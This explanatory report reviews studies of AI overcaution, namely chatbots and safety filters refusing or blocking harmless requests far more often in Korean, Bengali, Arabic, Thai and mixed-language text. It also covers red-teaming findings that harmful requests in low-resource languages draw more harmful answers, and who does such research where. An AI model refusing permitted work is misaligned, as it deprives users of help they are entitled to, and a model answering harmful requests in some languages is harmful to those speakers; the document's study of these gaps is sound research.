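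Companies report little safety work in languages other than English. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked chatbots whose makers had published a technical report. Twenty supported many languages, but the makers of only five reported safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language. Some companies may do more than they report.

Safety tests that cover languages other than English concentrate on a few of them. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025, whose datasets included 111 languages. Chinese appeared 22 times, French 19 and Italian 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appeared once each. Nearly 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the group with the most digital resources, and 7.7% included one from the group with almost none.

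### Why a model can be capable in a language and unsafe in it

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Most of that text is in English, but it contains enough Swahili or Bengali for a large model to learn to write them. In the second, called safety training, developers show the model harmful requests with suitable refusals, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. These examples are mostly in English. A model can therefore learn to explain something in Swahili without seeing a refusal in Swahili.

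Refusals can still carry over, because models tend to represent similar meanings in similar ways whatever the language. If a question about poisoning a well produces the same internal pattern in Swahili as in English, a model trained to refuse it in English should also refuse it in Swahili. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes some evidence for this. One study found that in safety-trained models, refusals depend on a similar internal direction in every language it examined. Another traced safe behaviour to a small set of neurons that several languages share.

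Several of the studies that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed found that safety training mainly helps in languages that were well represented in pretraining. Models also split text into short pieces before processing it, and they break words in many African languages into pieces that carry little meaning. As a result, a model may understand a harmful request well enough to answer it but not well enough to recognise that it should refuse.

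A model with almost no ability in a language is safe in it only because it can't write usable harmful text. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, dropped a set of copyright questions from an experiment because the model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Counting its failures as refusals would have made it look safer in Yoruba than in English. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This method measures which answers the model prefers, but not whether a user would get usable instructions from it.

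More safety training in other languages usually helps, but not always. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports that safety training in several languages can improve safety without lowering scores on a multilingual test of general knowledge. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026), which covers English and Italian, reports that safety training in English alone sometimes failed to improve a model's behaviour in Italian and made some models worse. Training in both languages repeatedly did worse than other remedies, while adding safety instructions to the prompt generally worked.

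The quality of the training examples seems to matter more than their number. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one experiment in which 40,000 carefully filtered Hindi examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another, researchers trained open models to copy a stronger model's refusals, and the rate of harmful answers rose by as much as 16.6 percentage points until the researchers removed the ambiguous refusals.

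Training a model in a new language can also make it less safe, even if the training data is harmless. Groups in Africa that adapt open models to local languages can improve a model's Hausa or Igbo while weakening its refusals, and they may not notice unless they test its safety again afterwards.

### Average and worst-case scores

Developers often report a single score averaged over all the languages tested, which can hide a low score in one of them. Yong and colleagues illustrate this with results from 2023 models. Vicuna, an open chatbot, had an average safety score of 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. If the average covers ten languages, the other nine average about 75.

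A hypothetical model that scored 65 in every language would average four points less than Vicuna and rank below it on most leaderboards, even though its Bengali score would be more than three times as high. Worst-case scoring, which ranks each model by its score in its weakest language, would place it well ahead of Vicuna.

Worst-case scoring also has weaknesses. Adding a language to a test can lower a model's worst score but never raise it, so a company that tests twenty languages will tend to look worse than one that tests five. The lowest of many scores is also the one most likely to be low by chance, especially if each language has few prompts. Publishing each language's score and number of prompts avoids both problems and lets anyone calculate the average and the minimum.

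Safety filters can miss far more harmful answers in another language than in English. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) introduces small filters that check a chatbot's answers before the user sees them. The multilingual version has an average F1 score of 83.1 across 17 languages, but it misses 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. The test uses the same 1,709 conversations in each language, about 284 of them with harmful answers, so the filter misses about 13 in English and 63 in Hindi.

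Safety filters can perform badly even in languages that are not low-resource. Mustafa and Wu report that the filter Amazon sells with its cloud service had an F1 score of 66.50% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese. Chinese has more digital text than almost any language except English, so a lack of data can't be the reason. The most likely explanation is that Amazon had not built the filter to handle Chinese.

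Scores in different languages aren't always comparable. In a competition to detect hate speech, the best system had a higher F1 score in Bodo (0.85) than in English (0.81), although Bodo had by far the fewest resources. The organisers attributed this partly to better labelling, since the Bodo labellers agreed with one another much more often, and the posts were also easier to classify. A fair comparison needs the same content in each language, which is the main reason researchers translate tests.

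### Has the gap narrowed?

The best-known figures come from old models. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach tested GPT-4 on a set of harmful requests. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that the model gave harmful answers to under 1% of them in English and 79% in low-resource languages. The 79% includes every request the model complied with in at least one of several languages, so the rate for a single language was lower. In 2024 the researchers who built MultiJail found that requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to get harmful answers as requests in high-resource ones. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of 1% in English and 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese, which probably also come from older models.

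The most useful recent comparison is in an appendix to *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a paper by the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Lee, Maurya and colleagues reran MultiJail on 13 models in ten languages and collected 81,900 answers. Models gave harmful answers 24.5% of the time in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% of the time in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The table shows the gap for each model. A negative number means the model was safer in the low-resource languages.

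| Model | Type | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | closed | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | closed | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | +0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | +2.8 |
| Kimi K2 | large open | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | large open | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 | large open | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | large open | −0.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | large open | +8.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | small open, 2024 | +0.7 |
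| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | small open, 2024 | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | small open, 2024 | +17.4 |

The average gap is 0.4 points for the five closed models, 0.9 for the five large open ones and 9.2 for the three small models from 2024. The overall gap of 2.3 points comes almost entirely from four models. Lee and colleagues report that the overall gap is not statistically significant, but an ordinary test on the roughly 57,000 answers in the two groups would find it highly significant. Their calculation must have used a unit other than the individual answer, so the size of each model's gap is a better guide than the significance test.

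These results are a large improvement on 2023. But a gap near zero means only that a model is about equally safe across the language groups, and it could be unsafe in all of them. Across all 13 models, more than a fifth of the answers were harmful even in the high-resource languages. MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on it or on similar material. It also consists of translated English prompts, so it doesn't test how models respond to prompts that Bengali or Swahili speakers would write themselves.

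#### Korean, Italian and Hindi

The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* compared English and Korean, and the results differed by type of model. Lee and colleagues first used prompts that expert testers had refined to draw out harmful answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, harm scores were about ten points lower in Korean than in English. The prompts probably lost some of their force in translation, since the testers had refined many of them in English against mostly American models, so the lower scores may not mean that the models are safer for Korean speakers.

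Short, plain requests for the same harmful content gave a fairer comparison. The 14 models complied with 9.6% of them overall. Compliance was on average 4.5 percentage points lower in Korean than in English for the five closed models, and 6.0 points higher for the five large open models. The average difference across all 14 models was under one point, which hides these opposite effects.

Models refused more requests of every kind in Korean than in English, and for some models the refusal rate on harmless requests was about twice as high. These extra refusals make the models less useful to Korean speakers. In a study that counts only harmful answers, they would look like an improvement in safety.

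Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) also found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that English sometimes draws more harmful answers than low-resource languages do. According to Lee and colleagues, the study attributes this partly to weaker models' lack of ability in those languages. That explanation doesn't fit Korean well, because the largest models write it fluently.

Most of the models tested in *AI Safety Lost in Translation* were less safe in Italian than in English, even though Italian is a high-resource language with plenty of text available. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, but the newest HaloGuard filter misses nearly five times as many harmful answers in Hindi as in English.

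#### Yoruba, Hausa and other languages with less data

Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small models in the table, on 75 harmful requests in English and the same 75 in five other languages. The model gave no harmful answers in English and 35 out of 375 in the other languages, with rates from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. In those languages, it gave harmful answers to 19% of the requests that came with a passage of background (24 of 125) and 4% of the rest (11 of 250).

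Gaikwad designed this small experiment to run on a laptop in two hours. Software translated the prompts and another model judged the answers, and no native speaker checked either. Gaikwad's significance test treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests. The experiment's result still agrees with that of Lee and colleagues' much larger study of the same model.

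There is less evidence about large recent models in West African languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe for people. They found few benchmarks for African languages. One tests how refusals weaken in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, and another, UbuntuGuard, uses questions from 155 African specialists. A model's good results in Swahili, which has more resources than most African languages, are weak evidence that it is safe in Igala.

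Gaikwad suggests why some languages could stay behind even as companies keep repairing their models. Companies learn about failures from users, journalists and public incident databases, and those databases draw mostly on English-language news. Reported failures lead to repairs, so English speakers' problems get fixed faster. Gaikwad accepts that such repairs probably account for much of the improvement since 2023.

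Reviews of this research tend to be more pessimistic than the newest results. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite nine studies to show that models are usually safer in English, but their search ended in mid-2025, so most of the models in those studies are now old. Researchers who look for a gap between languages are also more likely to publish if they find one. The gap has almost certainly narrowed for large models in widely tested languages, but nobody can say how far it has narrowed for languages that few people test.

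### What translated tests miss

Only eight of the 37 benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review consist entirely of material from native speakers. Two are entirely translated from English, two are synthetic, and 25 combine methods. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks centre on low-resource languages, and 13 of all 37 benchmarks cover no such languages. The scores for native material are uncertain because a second scorer's ratings agreed with the first's only slightly more often than expected by chance.

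Translation can change a safety test. ChatGPT refused to translate some of the unsafe material in the Chinese benchmark SafetyBench and softened some of the rest. SafetyBench switched to another translation service, but still had to drop its whole category of sensitive topics because correct answers to political questions differed between Chinese and English. Errors are common in ordinary translation too. LinguaSafe, a benchmark in 12 languages, cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay by having a language model adapt the text and people correct it. A model that receives a garbled prompt may give a harmless answer only because it didn't understand the question.

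#### Local slurs and mixed speech

A test translated from English contains translated English insults, so it would not include *inyenzi*, the Kinyarwanda word for "cockroach", which propagandists used for Tutsi during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. A filter that passed the translated test could let through a post calling for the extermination of "cockroaches". AfriHate avoids this problem by using posts collected with keywords from each culture and labelled by native speakers. Filters also have trouble with hatred that uses no insult. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2026 test of South-East Asian languages that found persistent weaknesses on implicit hate and the lowest accuracy in Tagalog.

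Many people also mix languages in one sentence, as Hindi and English speakers do across South Asia, but translators usually produce the standard written form of a single language. Mustafa and Wu scored the 27 safety benchmarks on whether they cover dialects and mixed speech. Eighteen got zero and only three got full marks, two of them from Singapore. These gaps matter because models give harmful answers more often to mixed-language questions than to English ones, and much more often to questions in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese or Minangkabau than to those in formal Indonesian.

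#### Local kinds of harm

A translated test also keeps the original's list of harms, so Indonesian and Arab researchers added categories of their own. A translator working from an American list would have no reason to add the dangerous supernatural beliefs in IndoSafety, or the difference between *zakat*, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity, which BengaliMoralBench covers.

ChatGPT gave unsafe or unsuitable answers to 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark that draws on Chinese values such as harmony and benevolence. On two other Chinese-language tests, the rates were 1.6% and 3.1%. The difference suggests that a test's content can matter a lot, but the FLAMES prompts were also written to be difficult, so culture probably accounts for only part of the gap.

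Local content can make models more or less safe. Lee and colleagues rewrote American scenarios with Korean institutions and places, and harm scores fell by about four points on average. They cite two other Korean studies that found the opposite. One used prompts that a language model had adapted to Korean culture, and the other used images and new questions about sensitive Korean history. Replacing an American agency with a Korean one changes only the setting of the harm, whereas the history questions cover a topic that an American test omits. New questions of this kind are more likely to reveal new failures.

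#### Harmless text that filters block

Filters can also block legitimate speech. In Rwanda, a filter trained to treat *inyenzi* ("cockroach") only as a slur would remove a question about cockroaches in a kitchen. Mustafa and Wu found only five safety benchmarks that systematically measure this kind of error, and seven that ignore it completely.

Some defences block text that a model finds statistically unusual, on the theory that attackers write strange prompts. In one test, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali questions and 97.9% of harmless questions in mixed languages. They would have scored very well on a test that contained only harmful requests. Claude showed a similar trade-off on LinguaSafe, giving fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but refusing more harmless requests.

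#### What translation is good for

Translation is cheap, allows direct comparison between languages, and can improve protection. One study that Lemofouet and colleagues review found that translating a post into English and checking it with an English classifier worked better than using a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. In this case English-centred research helps speakers of those languages, as the shared-risk view predicts, but only with harms that are still recognisable after translation. Translated training data made LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore, perform worse, while a version with local categories and real Singlish beat commercial filters across 17 benchmarks.

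Tests written by native speakers can be small, and they are expensive. In some of AfriHate's languages, fewer than 200 posts count as hate speech, so one unusual batch could change the result. Professionals who adapted prompts for RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark in 28 languages, earned between $19 and $54 an hour.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Existing studies compare finished models, so they can't separate the effect of safety training from everything else that differs between models or languages. Researchers could do so by training the same model in three ways and testing each version on the same material. Lee and colleagues have already shown how to separate a prompt's language from its setting, by writing each scenario in English and Korean with both American and Korean details. A larger version could work as follows:

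1. Choose six languages with different amounts of digital text, such as English, Italian, Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba.
2. Have native speakers of each language write 450 harmful requests and 450 harmless ones that look similar, based on life in their own country and without a list of harms to follow.
3. Have professionals translate every set into the other five languages.
4. Start from one open model that has had no safety training. Leave one copy as it is, give a second copy safety training in English only, and give a third the same amount of training spread over all six languages.
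5. Ask native speakers, who don't know which copy they are judging, to mark each answer as harmful, refused, harmless or incomprehensible.

It takes about 430 requests per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmful-answer rates of 5% and 10%, so Gaikwad's 75 are too few to rank languages. The third step requires 27,000 translations, which would cost between $86,000 and $243,000 if each took ten minutes and translators were paid at RTP-LX's rates. That is a lot of money for a university in Lagos but little for a leading AI company.

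Researchers would need the copy without safety training to measure how often the model can give a harmful answer in Yoruba at all. Otherwise, they could mistake poor Yoruba for good behaviour. The harmless requests would show whether a copy had become safer or just refused more requests of every kind.

If English-only training cut harmful answers in Yoruba by nearly the same proportion as in English, both for requests that Yoruba speakers wrote and for translated ones, then English-centred research would protect Yoruba speakers almost as well as English speakers. If it worked only on the translated requests, the problem would be the choice of harms, and translating more English safety data would do little to fix it. If it failed on both and the six-language training succeeded, the problem would be the training language, and companies could fix it without changing their lists of harms. Repeating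 the experiment with a small model and a large one would show whether the gaps are narrow in the newest large models because of their size or because of safety training in more languages.

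## Does researchers' location decide which harms they study?

The case for more research in poorer countries starts from the claim that researchers study harms they have encountered. The evidence partly supports this claim. Researchers are many times more likely to study people in their own country than chance would predict, but outsiders make most of the datasets about many poorer countries. Most of this evidence is about which people researchers study, and much less is about which harms they study.

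### Whose data researchers use

The best-known measurement is *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed all 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, the leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. (WEIRD is psychologists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) It analysed the 128 papers that studied people whose country could be established. In 84% of these, everyone studied was from a Western country, and in 63% everyone was from the United States. Nine papers (7%) studied only non-Western people.

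Standard datasets account for much of this. Ninety of the 128 papers used only public datasets, such as American census records on income or the records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The German loans appear in 13 papers, which is probably why Germany ranks second among the countries studied, with 20 papers. A researcher in Delhi who tests a method on those loans adds a paper about Germans. She may have a good reason, since reviewers can compare her results with those of other papers, but she is studying Germans because the dataset is standard in her field.

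Location matters more when researchers recruit people themselves. Septiandri and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of papers from CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. In that analysis, 81.2% of papers studied people from the same country as the authors' institution. Some of those matches would occur by chance, because so many authors and participants are American.

*AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026), a newer catalogue, covers 13,462 papers that introduce or extend a language dataset. It records which countries the data represent and where the institutions that made them are. It found clear evidence of a represented country for only 18.2% of the papers. The table covers the papers with both kinds of information. To allow for chance, the last column divides the share of a country's own dataset work that is about that country by the country's share of all such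 work worldwide.

| Country | Datasets about it | Made with a local institution | Share of local institutions' work that is about it | Share of all work that is about it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 620 | 370 | 26.5% | 14.4% | 2 |
| China | 364 | 272 | 61.5% | 8.5% | 7 |
| India | 227 | 122 | 51.3% | 5.3% | 10 |
| Brazil | 70 | 27 | 60.0% | 1.6% | 37 |
| Egypt | 55 | 6 | 11.5% | 1.3% | 9 |
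| Nigeria | 37 | 8 | 27.6% | 0.9% | 32 |

Nigerian institutions are roughly 32 times as likely to work on Nigeria as researchers worldwide are. But foreign institutions made 29 of the 37 datasets about Nigeria without a Nigerian partner, and 49 of the 55 about Egypt without an Egyptian one. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to judge, foreign institutions made most of the datasets without a local partner. Foreigners can do most of the research on a country that has few researchers, even if its own researchers are far more likely to study it.

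These ratios are rough. The Nigerian ratio is based on eight datasets, and a dataset that covers ten countries is counted ten times. The catalogue also includes only papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics, which publishes mostly in English. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (2022) warns that active local communities publish at local venues, often in other languages, so local researchers' share of the work is probably higher than the table shows.

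Fewer figures exist for researchers who work on safety. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of safety and ethics researchers, 47.3% of participants were in North America and 44.1% in Europe, leaving under 9% elsewhere. The organisers recruited partly at a conference and partly by looking for authors of influential papers, so the participants represent researchers who are easy to reach better than they represent the whole field.

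#### From people to topics

The best evidence that research topics also differ by country comes from *Whose fairness?*, the study of 692 papers on AI bias. Its five subject areas are general fairness methods, health, language models, recommender systems and methods for network data. Its percentages imply that 186 of the 337 papers with an American first author (55%) were on general fairness methods, compared with 4 of the 51 Chinese ones (8%). About half of the Chinese papers were on language models. Across all countries, the link between country and subject is weak to moderate, at 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

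But these are technical areas, and a paper on recommender systems could be about almost any harm. The Chinese pattern may reflect Chinese computer scientists' strength in language models more than any local view of what fairness requires.

A broader review, *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), found that first authors and the countries mentioned in titles and abstracts were mostly in the Global North. Authors in the Global South wrote about 5% of papers in earlier years, and their share rose sharply in 2023. The review probably undercounts papers about the United States, because people who write about American data often don't mention the country in the title.

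### What incident records leave out

Researchers who have not encountered a harm themselves could still learn of it from public records of AI failures. The three main collections are the AI Incident Database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and AIAAIC, an independent register of AI controversies. All three rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children.

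The AI Incident Database, the world's best-known record of AI harm, relies on volunteers to send in reports and editors to check them. The reports were all in English until the database began to index other languages and translate reports by machine, according to its *Multilingual Incident Reporting*. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, though a few search foreign news with translation software. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that the most active contributors are current or former editors. The database's coverage therefore depends heavily on what a small group reads.

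The OECD's monitor is automatic and much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm). It takes articles from Event Registry, a company that groups news stories by event, and language models decide which events involve harm from AI and assign a country to each. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes the method used until November 2024, mentions over 150,000 English articles a day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which describes the newer method, gives the same daily figure without specifying a language. The articles are probably still mostly in English.

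*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9% of the incidents recorded by AIAAIC were in the United States, 6.5% in Britain and 5.9% in China. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, but Americans use a lot of AI and have many journalists and lawyers, so nobody can tell from these figures how much more often AI harms them than people elsewhere.

An English-language filter can also favour countries outside the West. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of English-language news about AI in 27 countries, India supplied slightly more articles than Britain, and Nigeria more than China. But all four African countries in the sample, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Uganda, have English as an official language. Someone who relies on such news could learn about a scam in Nairobi but miss the same scam in Dakar, where the newspapers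 are in French.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident has to pass before it appears in a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database's maintainers then have to pick up the report and judge that the incident fits their definition. A modest difference at each filter could produce a large gap overall. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot scandal in California has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and a biased credit score in a country with few technology reporters has a 60% chance. The scandal would then have a 53% chance of appearing in the database and the credit score a 5% chance, a gap of more than ten to one.

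News also shapes what counts as an incident. An entry in the AI Incident Database describes a harmful "event", and reporters write about events. Credit scores that slightly lower thousands of loan offers, or a chatbot on which a child slowly comes to depend, seldom produce an event to report. Such harms would be underrepresented even if the database covered every newspaper in the world, but the bias is worse for people whose complaints rarely reach a court or a newsroom.

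Researchers then build on the same records. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) studied how the press in six countries covers AI risks. It preferred English-language outlets because the researchers could read them, and it took keywords from 529 incidents in the AI Incident Database. A harm missing from that database is less likely to appear in studies that draw on it.

### Three tests by people who know the language

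Several teams have built tests from local material instead of translating English ones. These teams found harms that translated tests would have missed, but their members did not always live in the country they were studying.

#### African languages

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of posts in 15 African languages from the social network X. Native speakers labelled each post as hateful, abusive or neutral. A translated test would have missed local insults such as the Rwandan *inyenzi*.

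AfriHate has 27 authors, who work at universities in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa, and in London, Hamburg, Montreal and Boston. The first author, Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad, has posts at Imperial College London and Bayero University in Kano, Nigeria. A study that assigned papers to the first author's main institution could count AfriHate as British. Most of the money probably came from the Lacuna Fund, which Google's charitable arm, the Rockefeller Foundation and Canada's development research agency created to pay for datasets in poorer countries.

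Several AfriHate authors are active in Masakhane, a network that has built translation systems and datasets for African languages since 2019. Masakhane began with volunteers and now has large foreign donors, including Google, which announced a $3 million grant in 2025. Most of its work is not about safety, but its members can label text in dozens of languages, which makes a project like AfriHate much easier to organise.

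AfriHate covers only posts on X, so it misses hatred that spreads by radio, voice message or private chat group, even though local researchers would know about it.

#### Indonesian languages

Before *IndoSafety* (2025), the Indonesian language model Cendol was trained on only 187 safety examples and tested on translated English benchmarks. *IndoSafety* has a first test set of 2,514 prompts, a second of 2,500 covering formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, and 2,014 training examples. It includes local categories, such as regional separatism, that a translated test would have missed.

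The team worked at Universitas Indonesia and MBZUAI, the university in Abu Dhabi behind much recent work on Arabic, so the Emirati government probably paid for some of the study. Fajri Koto, the team's senior member, is an Indonesian who works in Abu Dhabi. When research is counted by affiliation, this study counts for both Indonesia and the Emirates, while Koto's later work on Indonesian counts only for the Emirates.

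#### Bengali

Bengali has its own script, but people often type it in Latin letters on their phones and mix in English, and translated tests include neither kind of writing. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) tests six ways of writing the language, including dialect and text full of errors. Earlier research on Bengali mostly classified harmful posts and less often studied attacks on chatbots or chatbots' needless refusals.

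*BanglaShield* (2026), a separate project, tested how well eight systems sorted prompts into safe and unsafe in Bengali script and in Latin letters. PolyGuard-Qwen, a multilingual safety filter, missed 33% of the unsafe prompts in Bengali script and 60% in Latin letters. Command A+, a general-purpose model, missed 49% and 88%. Google's Gemma 4 barely changed (47% and 49%), so the difference isn't inevitable. Llama Guard 3 was the only system that missed fewer unsafe prompts in Latin letters, but it also wrongly flagged 20% of the safe ones, compared with 1% in Bengali script.

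The scores are also low. About two thirds of the prompts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every prompt would be right 66% of the time. Seven of the eight systems did worse than that on prompts in Latin letters.

The harm is an ordinary one, but its form is unfamiliar. Writing a test for it requires knowing how Bengali speakers type, and a Bengali speaker in Toronto knows that as well as one in Dhaka.

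### When location makes less difference

Researchers in poorer countries often have to study topics that others reward. The use of German loan data at FAccT is one example, and Egypt may be another. Nearly nine tenths of the dataset work involving Egyptian institutions is about other countries, though some of it comes from joint projects that cover many Arab countries.

Foreign partners can also shape the projects they work on. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) suggests that partners in rich countries may keep control of publication and credit while those in poor countries provide data and access to communities. This is a conjecture, because most of the paper's interviewees were in the Global North.

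Hiring local people to label data doesn't guarantee local judgment either. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, workers in the Global South who fear losing their pay label texts the way they think the client wants, not by their own judgment. A dataset labelled by hundreds of Kenyans could therefore still reflect what Californians find offensive, which is another reason to ask who wrote the labelling instructions.

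Research also covers the Global South unevenly. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) acknowledges that much research on "Global South" contexts, including its own, centres on India and its neighbours. Researchers in India are no more likely than researchers in Germany to know about harms in Bolivia.

Outsiders and migrants have done some of the best work on neglected groups. When the pandemic stopped school examinations in 2020, British authorities used an algorithm to estimate A-level grades, including those of pupils in Bangladesh. The algorithm relied on mock examinations, which Bangladeshi schools rarely hold, so pupils sat hurried tests of a kind they had never taken. Where a school had no digital record of past results, the algorithm used international averages, which were often lower than what the school had achieved.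 Upol Ehsan, a Bangladeshi researcher then at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the United States, led the study that documented this. The paper is American by affiliation, but an American team without his background might not have thought to study pupils in Dhaka.

### Why the correlation proves little

A researcher in Kano who studies hate speech in Hausa might do so because she lives there, because she speaks Hausa, because a donor funds research on African languages, or because a workshop on African languages will publish the result. These four usually occur together, so the fact that Nigerian institutions work on Nigeria cannot show which one matters.

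These explanations have different implications. If language matters most, a company in London could hire Hausa speakers and get much the same research. If money matters most, a donor could pay for the research anywhere. If people are held back by having nowhere to publish, a conference could solve the problem without a new laboratory. A laboratory in Nigeria is indispensable only if living there matters in itself.

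Some evidence suggests that whom researchers study depends heavily on the venue and the kind of data. *WEIRD ICWSM* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) applied the FAccT method to 420 papers from a conference on social media research. Of these, 37% studied only Westerners, less than half the FAccT figure. Researchers can download posts from Brazil or Turkey without leaving home, but not loan records. Part of the difference is an artefact of how papers that did not give their users' country were treated. Septiandri and colleagues assumed that these users were spread across the world like the platform's other users, so such a paper could hardly count as exclusively Western.

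The effect of money is just as hard to separate from that of location. Nwatu and colleagues found that rich countries appear in far more datasets, and that countries with more universities tend to have more datasets (a correlation of 0.65). Countries with similar numbers of universities still differ a lot, so capacity isn't the whole explanation. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) reports that many researchers in poorer countries have little computing power and few labelled examples. These researchers may not test large models on local harms simply because they can't afford to run them.

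The harms researchers want to study can also affect where they live and whom they work with. At CHI, papers by authors from several countries were less likely to study only Westerners, and Septiandri and colleagues take this as a reason to encourage international collaboration. But a team that already plans to interview people in Kenya will look for a Kenyan partner, so the topic may have led to the collaboration. Similarly, a Nigerian student who is most interested in loss of control has good reasons to move to Berkeley. If such students leave, the researchers who stay in Nigeria will be more likely to be interested in other harms.

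### What new capacity would change

Governments and donors have four main options, and none of them comes with a before-and-after study of what researchers went on to investigate.

A national safety institute creates permanent jobs and is the only option likely to get access to unreleased models, but its topics depend on the government that pays for it. South Korea's institute helped build the best available comparison of harmful answers in English and Korean. Of the five projects India's institute chose, three were about deepfakes or forgery, which worry most governments, and only one was plainly about Indian life. The African institute that some researchers have proposed would probably do useful work on fraud and hate speech, but it would struggle to study police cameras.

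Grants to local groups have a better record of getting local harms studied. AfriHate exists because funders paid many small teams. Such grants can be small. A year of the Singapore institute's budget would pay for several hundred benchmarks like MBZUAI's $10,000 test of Arabic dialogues. But donors have their own preferences, and a grant for "low-resource languages" will produce research on languages even where people are more worried about losing their jobs.

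Paying for material written by native speakers has the clearest measured effect. Such material improved Singapore's LionGuard 2, and *BanglaShield* found faults in filters sold as multilingual. It also helps if local people judge the answers as well as write the questions. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), safety researchers have mostly varied their human raters by gender, age and ethnicity, which may miss differences between cultures. But a test changes a model only if the model's developer takes the results into account.

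The easiest option is for conferences to require authors to state which languages and countries their data represent. Septiandri and colleagues recommend adding this to the checklists that authors already fill in. This information is often missing; Nwatu and colleagues could not establish a country for 74% of datasets, even after accepting indirect evidence. There is no evidence that disclosure makes researchers change topic, but it would stop English-only results from passing as general ones and make it possible to measure whether other interventions work.

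A fifth idea is to improve incident records, which Iradukunda (2026) argues for in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, on the AI Incident Database's blog. A few paid editors who read Swahili, Amharic, French and Portuguese might add more unfamiliar harms to the database than a new laboratory would discover in the same time, because local newspapers have already reported some of them.

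Grants for tests written by native speakers, together with a disclosure rule, look like the best use of a small budget. They would do little about surveillance or lost jobs, which require fieldwork to study, and living in the country probably matters more for fieldwork than for writing prompts.

### Studies that would settle it

The simplest study would record, for each safety or ethics paper, where its authors work, whom it studies and which harm it examines. It could borrow the scheme in *A bibliometric analysis and scoping study to identify English-language perspectives on slums* (2024), which classes a paper as domestic if all its authors work in the country they study, foreign if none do, and collaborative if some do. A good starting point would be the 42 ethics papers on the Global South that Silva and Oduro counted without recording where the authors worked.

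The people who identify which harms each paper studies should not see the authors' names or institutions, because knowing where a paper was written might lead them to see the local harms they expect. They also need a list of harms from outside the field. They could survey residents of several countries about how AI has harmed them or people they know, and check which of those harms appear in the papers.

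This would describe the pattern much better but would not explain it. To separate the causes, researchers need cases where one cause changes and the others stay the same. The table shows what each explanation predicts for research on harms in Nigeria.

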